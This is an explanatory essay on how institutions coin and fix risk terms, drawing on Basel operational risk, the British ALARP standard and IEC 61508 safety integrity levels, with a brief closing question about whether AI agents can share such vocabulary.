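# How institutions coin risk vocabulary and whether AI agents can share it

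## What a risk vocabulary is and how it helps people coordinate

A risk vocabulary is a set of terms with agreed meanings for describing possible harm, its likelihood and what to do about it. Bank supervisors, safety engineers, intelligence analysts and air traffic controllers each have one. They keep these vocabularies mainly to coordinate, meaning that several parties choose actions that fit together because they understand a term the same way. Established terms tend to sound as if they had always existed. Banks must now hold capital against "operational risk", for example, but hardly any bankers thought in terms of it in the early 1990s.

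### How "operational risk" became a category

Banks used to sort their risks into market risk, the danger that prices move against them, and credit risk, the danger that a borrower fails to pay. Fraud, computer failures, botched payments and lawsuits fell into a leftover category. Michael Power's *The Invention of Operational Risk* (2003) traces how that category got a name. An American body that writes guidance on internal control coined "operations risk" in 1991, but the term did not catch on until the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision took up the subject later in the decade. The Committee, a group of central bankers formed in 1974, relies on national supervisors to put its recommendations into force. In June 1999 it published proposals for new capital rules, Basel II, that included operational risk. Power examined the annual reports of ten major banks and found only two that mentioned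 the concept before 1998.

Power thinks the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995 and the scandal at Daiwa became textbook cases of operational risk only after the Committee had created the category. The popular story credits the category to Nick Leeson, the trader whose hidden dealings brought down Barings, but the Committee was already reconsidering its 1988 rules. A coined term may therefore partly shape the examples that seem to prove its worth.

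Operational risk was hard to define. For the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Management* (1998), a working group interviewed about thirty large banks and found no agreed definition. Many banks meant any risk that was not market or credit risk. Others meant losses from human or technical error, and some treated technology as a separate category. Industry associations then ran a survey, and according to Euromoney's article on the results, *Risk management*, 48% of the firms still defined operational risk by what it was not. One of the sponsors recalled fifteen banks meeting for four hours to agree on how to categorise losses. They argued over whether to include general business risk, such as a change in EU competition law, and left it out.

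The Basel Committee adopted the resulting definition of operational risk, which covered direct or indirect loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The version now in force, in the Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), drops the words "direct or indirect", includes legal risk and excludes strategic and reputational risk.

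These boundaries affected people's jobs. Power, drawing on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, argues that defining operational risk partly means deciding whom one can sensibly blame. A payment error can be blamed on the technicians who run the payment system, but the collapse of Barings was a failure of senior management. A wider definition covers more departments. Internal auditors, who had ranked low in the 1980s, gained influence, and lawyers began to describe their work as managing "legal risk".

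Then came the money. Supervisors require banks to hold capital as a cushion against unexpected losses, and the Committee first proposed that operational risk should account for 20% of the existing minimum. A news report of the time, *Basel cuts op risk charge benchmark to 12%*, explains that the regulators had estimated the 20% from a sample of banks and that many banks objected it was far too high. The Committee gave way. The Basel Committee's *Basic indicator approach*, the simplest of the three methods in Basel II, came down to one line:

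capital for operational risk = 15% × average annual gross income over the past three years

The average excludes any year with zero or negative income. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/48/EC* (2006) put the same 15% into EU law. Under this formula, a bank with an average gross income of €2 billion held €300 million, regardless of how many frauds it had suffered.

The current rules, which date from January 2023, again take a bank's own past losses into account. The charge is the product of two numbers. The first grows with the bank's "business indicator", a measure of size built mostly from its income statement. A bank with an indicator of €35 billion starts from €5.37 billion. The second number is a multiplier, which rises above one when fifteen times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years exceeds the first number. For this bank, that happens when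 losses average more than about €358 million a year. National supervisors may also fix the multiplier at one for every bank, so that past losses no longer affect the charge. In the United States, it is still unsettled which banks the charge will cover. Regulators proposed new capital rules in March 2026 and rescinded a plan from 2023, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Clancy (2026) reports in *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges* that banks in two of the regulators' categories could opt out.

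The early charge was a poor measure of operational risk, because large operational losses are rare and in 1998 many banks had no historical data on their own losses. Power quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who called the new emphasis partly a smokescreen for extra capital that supervisors wanted anyway. Still, the category led banks to appoint operational risk managers and start collecting loss data, even while they disagreed over what the term meant. Power argues that the difficulty of defining the term made it more important.

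### Risk, and four ways of fixing a term

In most technical settings, risk has two parts: how likely a harm is, and how bad it would be. The 1998 survey describes risk this way for banks, which have to estimate both the probability of a loss event and its size. People often multiply the two. A clerical error that costs £1,000 and happens fifty times a year produces an average loss of £50,000 a year, and so does a disaster that costs £50 million and happens once in a thousand years. The bank can pay for the clerical errors out of income, but the disaster might bankrupt it. The product alone hides this difference, which is what a manager most needs to know. Banks have other ways to combine probability and size into one number, among them Value at Risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability.

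Donato and Barton (2025), in *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, observe that scholars and institutions share no single definition of risk, and their own proposal does not include probability. In their example, Paul walks under an unstable ceiling. The instability is a physical fact about the ceiling, but in their account the risk exists only because Paul is underneath and does not want to be hurt. It disappears if he stops caring whether he is hurt. The same ceiling is an opportunity for an enemy who wants Paul crushed.

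There are several ways to fix what a term means, and they differ in how much they leave to the user.

A word leaves nearly everything. Two bankers can both say "fraud" and have different cases in mind.

An operational definition gives the test for whether a term applies. The Committee's table of loss types has seven top-level categories with examples under each, and it explicitly covers some awkward cases. For example, a loss from insider trading counts as "clients, products and business practices" if the employee was trading on the firm's account, and as "internal fraud" otherwise.

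A standard is a published document that sets out definitions and procedures for many parties to use. One example is the Basel framework, which contains the table and also requires a bank to write down its criteria for sorting losses and to let auditors review its procedures.

An ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of things in a domain and their relations, written so that people or programs can share it. In Donato and Barton's ontology, every risk is a "role", a property that a thing has because of its circumstances. A program can infer from this that no risk exists without something to bear it. If an unstable ceiling puts Paul in danger, an earlier proposal by Grenier and Barton identifies the risk with the ceiling's instability itself. Databases built on the two ontologies would both record that Paul was in danger, but they would classify the risk as different kinds of thing.

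### Convention: everyone applies the term alike

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gives a reason to go along with someone else's term, starting from what he calls coordination problems. When a telephone call is cut off, for example, the two people fail to reconnect if both call back or both wait. Neither much minds who calls, so each tries to guess what the other will do. Drivers choosing a side of the road are in the same position, and Lewis argues that people choosing a language are too.

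Two banks face the same structure when they pool their loss records, as banks have done to make up for scarce data. Suppose each must choose a category for insider trading, and the pooled figures are useful only if both choose the same one. Each cell in the table below gives the benefit to bank A and then to bank B.

| | B files it under fraud | B files it under business practices |
|---|---|---|
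| **A files it under fraud** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A files it under business practices** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Either matching pair works, and once the banks have settled on one, neither gains by switching on its own. Lewis calls a regularity like this a convention when several conditions hold, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in full. Everyone conforms and expects the others to. Their preferences over the outcomes are roughly the same. Each wants everyone to conform if nearly everyone does, and would want the same for some alternative rule if nearly everyone followed that instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

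A risk term should help people coordinate to the extent that they all apply it the same way and can count on each other to do so. One can test how consistently people apply a term by giving different users the same cases and counting how often they classify them differently.

Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause. Margaret Gilbert argues that Lewis demands too much conformity, since a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes even though few of them still do. (Lewis's final version did allow for occasional exceptions.) For risk vocabulary, the clause about similar preferences looks weakest. Power describes departments with a reason to hide an operational loss, or to pass it off as a credit or market loss, because an honest label could raise their capital charge. Such a department would rather mislabel even when everyone else labels correctly, so Lewis's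 mechanism is not enough to make it label correctly, and somebody has to check its books.

### Boundary objects: partial agreement is enough

Star and Griesemer (1989) observe that people often cooperate without agreeing. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where people handled the same specimens for different reasons. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about how environment shapes species. Its patron, Annie Alexander, cared about preserving a record of California's wildlife and had little interest in the theories. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping and collecting, and trappers wanted to be paid.

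Star and Griesemer call such things boundary objects. Each group can adapt them to its own needs, yet they are "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Star and Griesemer describe four types. A repository, such as the museum's collection, lets people take what they need without first negotiating their purposes. An ideal type, such as the concept of a species, is vague enough to suit many places. Objects with coincident boundaries share an outline but have different contents. For example, the collectors' maps of California showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones. The last type is the standardised form, such as the one a collector filled in for each animal.

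On this account, a term can be useful even when its users mean partly different things by it, as long as enough stays fixed for them to recognise it as the same term. "Operational risk" fits this account fairly well. Auditors, lawyers and payments staff each had their own version, and Power describes the category as a meeting place for separate concerns.

Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success as much to Grinnell's strict methods as to its boundary objects. His collectors could believe what they liked about evolution, but they had to record the habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook. Star and Griesemer are therefore not saying that vagueness is good for cooperation. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star objected that much of the later literature had focused on flexible interpretation and neglected the rest of the model. The two theories are thus closer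 than they first appear. Lewis's theory explains the notebook well, since any deviation spoils the record, but it explains the museum around it less well. The theories still differ on how much of a term's meaning has to be as standardized as the notebook.

### Software as a user of risk terms

Both theories are about people, but some of the newer users of risk terms are programs. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and acts through software tools, for example by searching a company's files, sending an email or deleting a database. Agents exchange messages with tools and with each other under a protocol, a set of rules for the form and order of messages. A protocol can guarantee that a label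 such as "destructive" arrives intact, but not that the receiving program applies it as the sender did. For this reason, some designers of agent languages in the 1990s gave each message a field for naming the ontology behind its terms. The people in Lewis's theory form expectations about each other's expectations, and Grinnell's allies had years to bargain over their differences. Whether language models have any equivalent way to coordinate has to be tested by experiment.

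### Five questions to ask of a risk term

Vocabularies from finance, engineering, aviation and software are hard to compare on their own terms. Five questions apply to all of them.

1. What decision does the term change? Somebody should do something different because the term applies.
2. How does one test whether a case falls under it? The test may be a calculation, a checklist, a court's judgement or nothing at all.
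3. Who answers for misuse, and to whom?
4. Can one party pass the term to another without the analysis behind it, and can the receiver still act on it correctly?
5. How do people revise the term when it turns out to be wrong or out of date, and how do its other users find out?

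## "As low as reasonably practicable" in British safety law

British employers must reduce risks at work until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, but they do not have to eliminate them. This standard determines how much they must spend on safety. Parliament did not give employers a figure, as Basel II did for banks when it specified the percentage of income to set aside. Most of the standard's current meaning comes from a 1949 coal-mining case and from the regulator that has applied it since the 1970s.

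### The price of a safe roof

Part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines. The board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's case-law summary, *Reasonably Practicable*. But under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable", as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains.

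In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If there is a "gross disproportion" between them, and the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice, the owner has done enough. The widow won because the board had not shown this.

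On this reading, the law requires some precautions whose costs exceed their benefits, but not every precaution that is physically possible. Asquith called the weighing a "computation", but he used no numbers and gave no ratio at which a disproportion becomes gross.

### From coal mines to every workplace

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the phrase to work in general. Employers must ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and they owe a similar duty to other people whom the work might endanger. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that cases from before 1974 still influence how lawyers understand the phrase. Edwards's widow sued for damages, but the general duties in the 1974 Act give an injured person no right to sue. An employer who breaks them commits a crime, and the Health and Safety Executive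 (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, enforces them together with local authorities.

A prosecutor normally has to prove every part of a crime, but section 40 of the Act makes an exception. Once the prosecutor has shown that an employer failed to ensure safety, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer who argues that a precaution would have cost too much therefore has to produce the evidence. This is sensible, since the employer is the one who knows the plant and its costs.

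The Act uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) and never the term ALARP, which risk specialists prefer. Strictly, SFAIRP limits a duty, while ALARP describes the level of risk that remains once an employer has met that duty. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the regulator's guide for its own staff, treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* does the same for the nuclear industry.

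The European Commission thought the phrase "reasonably practicable" was too lenient on employers. A European directive of 1989 requires employers to ensure the safety of workers in every aspect of their work. Member states may excuse employers for unforeseeable circumstances and exceptional events, but the directive contains no excuse based on cost. In Case C-127/05 the Commission asked the European Court of Justice to find that Britain had failed to implement the directive properly. The Court dismissed the action in June 2007, and Britain kept the phrase. The Court held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short. Some British regulations that implement European directives set a different standard, so an employer cannot assume that ALARP is the test for every hazard.

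### Risks too high to run and too low to bother with

Asquith's test compares one precaution with one risk, and doesn't settle whether some risks are too high to accept, however great the sacrifice needed to reduce them. Sir Frank Layfield addressed that question in his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, because he thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

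"Tolerable" was a new word in this setting, and HSE distinguished it from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they put up with it to get some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. An acceptable risk is one they are prepared to take more or less as it is.

In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set out the framework for hazards in general. The framework has three regions, whose boundaries are set by a person's annual chance of dying from the hazard.

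| Region | Workers | Members of the public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | Change the activity or stop it, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1 million | below 1 in 1 million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the legal duty remains |

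HSE set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because that was roughly the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran a higher risk. For the public, HSE set the limit at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point, proposed that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because the average depends on which workers are counted. Including office staff, for example, lowers the average without making anyone safer. HSE did adopt another of Barnes's figures, a risk of 1 in 100,000 to any member of the public, as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, but it kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large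 industrial plants generally.

HSE observes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, 1 in 14,564 in mining and 1 in 21,438 in construction, all far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Regulators can also act on risks below the lower boundary. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which would count as broadly acceptable, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap checks on heaters and putting their tenants at greater risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run such activities, even though the historical risk of death was low.

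The figures are a rough guide for regulators, and HSE warns against using them as rigid benchmarks. Others use them too, including engineers who need a tolerable level of risk before they can choose a safety integrity level, a grade of how dependable a safety function must be. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how the targets have been used in practice.

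### A worked calculation

Most arguments about ALARP concern the middle region. Suppose 20 people work beside a machine that gives each of them a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in any year. A new guard would cut this to 1 in 20,000 and last 25 years.

reduction in yearly risk for each worker = 1/5,000 − 1/20,000 = 0.00015

expected deaths averted = 0.00015 × 20 workers × 25 years = 0.075

The employer then needs a value for averting a death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, a figure derived from the one that the transport department used to appraise road schemes. It represents a price for small reductions in risk spread over many people, and HSE stresses that it is not what society or a court would put on the life of a particular person. With an illustrative £2 million at today's prices, the sum continues:

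benefit = 0.075 × £2 million = £150,000

If the guard costs £300,000 and its benefit is worth £150,000, it fails a plain cost-benefit test. Under the ALARP test, the employer must install it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" means more than three times the benefit, the employer would have to spend up to £450,000, so the guard would be compulsory.

The factor of three is also only an illustration. HSE's guide gives no number and states that there is "no simple formula for computing what is ALARP". Under the guide, the larger the initial risk, the more the costs may exceed the benefits before the disproportion counts as gross. Close to the upper limit, HSE expects an employer to make a considerable effort even for a marginal improvement. Near the bottom of the tolerable region, it may not be worth spending anything.

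The same calculation also limits the duty. After the employer has fitted the guard, the remaining risk is 0.025 expected deaths over 25 years, worth £50,000. The employer would not have to spend more than £150,000, even on a device that removed all of that risk.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the answer. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death, the benefit of the guard falls to £75,000 and the employer may refuse to pay more than £225,000. If the original risk was really 1 in 2,500, the benefit rises to £350,000 and the guard passes even the plain test. Few employers know the risk from one machine to within a factor of two. The cost may be just as doubtful, since the estimate usually comes from the industry that would have to pay. HSE warned in 1992 that such an estimate "may well be exaggerated". HSE therefore treats a calculation as one consideration among several.

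### Good practice in place of arithmetic

Most firms never do this calculation. HSE decides the great majority of cases by comparing an employer's precautions with "good practice", the standards it has recognised as satisfying the law for a given kind of hazard. It settles these standards in discussion with employers, trade unions, trade associations, suppliers and safety professionals. Some appear in Approved Codes of Practice, others in ordinary guidance. An employer who wants to do something different must satisfy HSE that the alternative controls the risk at least as well.

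Good practice is also the part of ALARP that people can pass on most easily. A small workshop can follow a code on ventilation without knowing what value anyone put on a death. The statement that a risk "is ALARP" is much less useful without the analysis behind it. It means that somebody judged further precautions grossly disproportionate at that site and time, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the remaining risk is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 500,000. A firm also cannot copy the verdict from one plant to another. HSE accepts that it may not be reasonably practicable to bring older equipment up to modern standards, so a risk that is ALARP in a 1970s factory may break the law in a new one.

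New technology and new knowledge change what counts as ALARP. If a better control becomes cheap enough, employers have to consider it. If a hazard turns out to be worse than people thought, HSE presses for stronger precautions, and if it turns out to be milder, HSE should accept weaker ones. A few companies cannot raise the standard for everyone by adopting a stricter practice, because HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce it until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice.

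For complex or unfamiliar hazards, good practice may be missing or insufficient. Employers then follow what exists and work out from first principles whether to do more. They can often decide this using common sense too. Formal calculations are mainly for high-hazard industries and new technologies.

### Is the term too vague?

HSE illustrates gross disproportion with two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Critics worry about the cases in between, where two competent engineers can reach opposite conclusions about the same guard by choosing different factors. Many people in the industry told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2025, that they wanted a fresh look at ALARP, particularly at how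 to interpret "reasonably practicable".

Some lawyers object to the factor itself because the words "gross disproportion" do not appear in the Act. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a case about workers with partial hearing loss. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a passage from the judgment that calls the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". On that view, an employer need only show that it did all that was reasonably practicable, with no extra weight given to safety.

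The usual defence is that Parliament left the phrase open on purpose, and that HSE and the courts have since made it more specific. HSE calls the flexibility "a great advantage", because employers can choose the method that suits them and try new ones. Its codes and guidance supply detail, and prosecutors can use them in court as evidence of what was reasonably practicable. In a 1990 case about the car maker Austin Rover, the House of Lords identified the relevant factors as the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of preventing it. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled against a man who had been severely injured after climbing into an electricity substation. He argued that the operator had not fenced it properly, but the court found that nobody could have foreseen that he would climb such a high fence.

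This defence is convincing for hazards that thousands of firms share. A roofing contractor and an inspector can agree about scaffolding because both know the code, even if they understand "gross" differently. The courts have given less help with unusual cases. They have settled which factors count in Asquith's comparison of risk and sacrifice, but in more than 75 years they have not set a ratio at which the disproportion between them becomes gross.

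Another drawback of relying on a regulator for precision is that the regulator's interpretation can shift while the law stays the same. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that the nuclear sector's interpretation of the tolerability framework "has drifted over time" towards excessive caution. Its main example is a target in the guidance of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear sites. The target for the public's radiation dose from a site is 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources.

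The target has some basis in HSE's risk estimates. In 1992 HSE put the yearly risk of death from a dose of 1 millisievert a year at about 1 in 20,000. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as regulators assume, 0.02 millisieverts a year corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1 million, the upper limit of the broadly acceptable region. The dispute is over what that limit means. Below it, HSE said, a regulator would not usually ask for further safety measures. The government complains that regulators have used the dose target to demand costly upgrades that bring no health benefit.

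In its final report of November 2025, the taskforce recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate", in light of a "multi-faceted consideration of the level of risk". Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had already proposed essentially the same test. The new test might spare the employer in the worked example a £300,000 guard, but it seems no less vague. "Proportionate" has no number attached either, and it would lack the decades of case law behind the old test.

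The government chose instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. The term is easy to misuse, and the government swapped cost and benefit in its own account when it wrote that employers must act provided that "the benefit in risk reduction is not 'grossly disproportionate' to the cost". Read literally, this would excuse employers from precautions that greatly reduce risk for very little money.

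Ministers promised to consult on the definition by the summer of 2026 and to finish the change by the end of the year. They also promised that an expert panel would report by June, defining the terms of the tolerability framework for nuclear use. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported the Centre for British Progress's assessment that some of the work on risk definitions was more than 90 days late. In the same week, ONR published a new policy on good practice, reminding inspectors that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and that they may look for it in other industries. ONR has also revised its principles for assessing safety cases and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited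 to shape new safety rules* (2026).

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex oppose the wider reforms. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government's drive is based on assumption and plays down the risks to safety.

HSE's general guide, updated in April 2023, keeps gross disproportion as the test for everyone. If the government writes a different threshold into law for nuclear sites alone, a chemical works could have to buy a safety device that a nuclear reactor may leave out, even though the same phrase in the same Act applies to both.

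## Safety integrity levels in engineering

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. A safety function is an action that equipment takes to prevent an accident, such as closing a valve when reactor pressure gets too high. Every SIL has a range of permitted failure rates, whereas British courts never put a number on "gross disproportion". A plant owner can specify the grade in an order, and a supplier in another country can build to it.

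### From relays to software

Before the 1980s, industrial plants ran their safety functions on relays, simple switches whose wiring an engineer could trace. Programmable controllers could do more and could check themselves for faults. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that many specialists distrusted them because a software fault can stay hidden until an unusual combination of conditions triggers it.

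The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) lists several problems with early installations, including poor planning, inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for checking software, and documents that did not match what was in the plant. There was no common way for a buyer to specify how dependable a shutdown system had to be, or for a supplier or assessor to show that it met that requirement.

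National bodies tried to fix this. HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987. Germany drafted a standard, VDE 0801, and the inspection body TÜV was already certifying controllers against the draft. An American society of instrument engineers wrote a standard for the process industries. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) reports that responses to HSE's guidelines showed demand for one generic standard. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published that standard, IEC 61508, between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010.

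HSE had also studied 34 incidents involving control systems. In 60% of them, the cause was present before the system went into service, often as an error in the specification. Brazendale, who worked for HSE, admitted that the sample was too small to be statistically significant, although other studies suggested the same pattern. Testing a finished product against a bad specification would not catch such errors, so IEC 61508 covers a system's whole life, from the first hazard analysis to dismantling.

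A third edition is nearly ready. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. The foreword to a draft of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that users are responsible for making sure they have the latest version.

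### The four levels

IEC 61508 has separate scales for functions that rarely have to act and functions that act often or all the time.

| Level | Needed at most about once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
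| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The limits in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

Suppose the pressure in a reactor surges dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion at most once in 20,000 years. A sensor, a controller and a valve together perform the shutdown function, which should stop a surge from causing an explosion.

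demands per year = 1/10 = 0.1

tolerable explosions per year = 5/100,000 = 0.00005

highest permitted chance of failure = 0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

This lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the owner needs a SIL 3 function.

The tolerable frequency has to come from outside the standard, such as from company policy or a regulator's limits on tolerable risk. IEC left it out because, as Brazendale explains, the appropriate level of safety is a legal question. Owners do not always calculate, and the University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) lists several other methods, including charts on which a team picks categories for severity and frequency.

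If surges came once in 25 years, the function would be allowed to fail on 1 demand in 800, which is only SIL 2 and cheaper to build. An owner therefore has a reason to assume that surges are rare. To prevent this, the 1995 draft did not let anyone assume that an ordinary control system would cause a demand less often than once in ten years, unless its makers had also followed the standard.

Another way to reach SIL 2 is to add a mechanical relief valve. If the valve handles nine surges in ten, the electronic function can be allowed to fail on 1 demand in 200. But this calculation assumes that the valve and the electronic function fail independently, and one blocked pipe might disable both.

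### From plant owner to certifier

The owner enters "SIL 3" beside the shutdown function in the safety requirements specification and usually hires an engineering company to design the system. That company buys the sensor, controller and valve from manufacturers who developed them under IEC 61508. An independent certifier, such as exida or one of the TÜV companies, has often certified the products. The manufacturer and certifier don't need to know how often the pressure surges in this reactor.

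Each of them learns from the label what to do. Lundteigen gives the example of an ABB safety controller. Its manual allows engineers to program SIL 3 functions with function block diagrams, a graphical language, but allows sequential function charts only up to SIL 2. ABB's software can block an engineer from loading a program that breaks the rules for its level, so here a machine also acts on the label.

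Suppliers liked the arrangement. One of them, MTL, said the standard gave suppliers and users a common framework, according to Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002). MTL was selling certified products at the time, so it had a commercial interest in the standard.

Stating only the level loses some information. A function that fails on 1 demand in 1,100 is also SIL 3, but in this plant it would allow about 9 explosions in 100,000 years, nearly twice what the owner will tolerate. The specification should therefore state the figure of 1 in 2,000 as well as the level.

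The owner stays responsible for every phase, including contractors' work. In the process industries, an independent team must assess the system before start-up. Typically one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site, checking a sample of the documents. The owner must then record failures for as long as the plant runs, often 10 to 30 years, and recalculate whether the function still meets its target. Authorities can keep a product off the market or shut a plant down. IEC certifies nothing and accepts no liability for how others use the standard.

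### Failures that nobody can count in advance

The worked example treats failure as a matter of chance, which is reasonable for random hardware failures, such as a valve sticking or a sensor corroding. These happen at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate how often from the records of many similar parts.

Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, installation or maintenance, and they recur whenever the same circumstances do. Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures are systematic. If a programmer sets the pressure limit too high, the shutdown function will miss every dangerous surge that stays below it, however reliable the hardware is.

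Testing can demonstrate reliability only up to a point. To be 95% confident that a function fails on fewer than 1 demand in 2,000, an engineer would need about 6,000 realistic test demands without a failure. For a continuous function at SIL 4, the equivalent test would take about 34,000 years. Any change to the software could require repeating the test from the beginning.

IEC 61508 prescribes methods for preventing systematic failures, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Automated checking of error-prone program code, for example, is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but has no recommendation at the two lower levels. A developer who skips a highly recommended method has to explain why. These requirements come from experience and professional judgement, not from measurements showing that a given method produces a given failure rate.

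In its 2025 draft, the IEC concedes that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failure, but it lets them claim the target failure rate for a function if they have met all the requirements. For software, "SIL 3" is therefore evidence of how carefully people worked, even though the table expresses it as a failure rate.

### Redmill's criticisms and the replies

The safety consultant Felix Redmill thought that many people who used the term "safety integrity level" did not understand it. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), he compared three standards and found that each derived the levels differently. IEC 61508 starts from how much a function must reduce a risk. A 1994 guideline from the British motor industry started from how well the occupants could still control a vehicle after a failure. The British defence standard used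 the severity of the accident and, for a backup function, the chance that the first function would fail.

Of the standards Redmill examined, only the defence standard allowed engineers to combine lower safety integrity levels (SILs) into a higher one, under strict rules about independence. Somebody once told him, in a discussion of IEC 61508, that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". Mistakes are easy to make here, and one of Redmill's own examples multiplies two hourly failure rates as though one were a probability of failing on demand.

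Standards bodies have since made the levels more uniform by basing industry-specific standards on IEC 61508, including one for process plants. But machinery makers can still choose between two standards, because the older one was already in wide use when the newer one arrived.

Redmill also objected to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump". A level applies to a safety function in a particular plant, and the pump alone doesn't determine what it will protect. Arithmetic supports him. Suppose the sensor, controller and valve each fail on 4 demands in 10,000, which is in the SIL 3 range. The function fails if any one of them does, so it fails on about 12 demands in 10,000, which is only SIL 2.

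A SIL also leaves out properties that matter. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to restart. Fast recovery was crucial there, but a SIL concerns how often a function fails. A safety system can also create hazards, for example by releasing a smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire.

The IEC has partly accepted the point about components. Under its 2025 draft, engineers can apply the standard to part of a function, but that part does not get a final SIL. The draft also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved, meaning the level for which its makers' precautions against systematic failure are good enough. Suppliers therefore have a more accurate term to advertise, but Lundteigen reports that people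 still call product certificates "SIL certificates".

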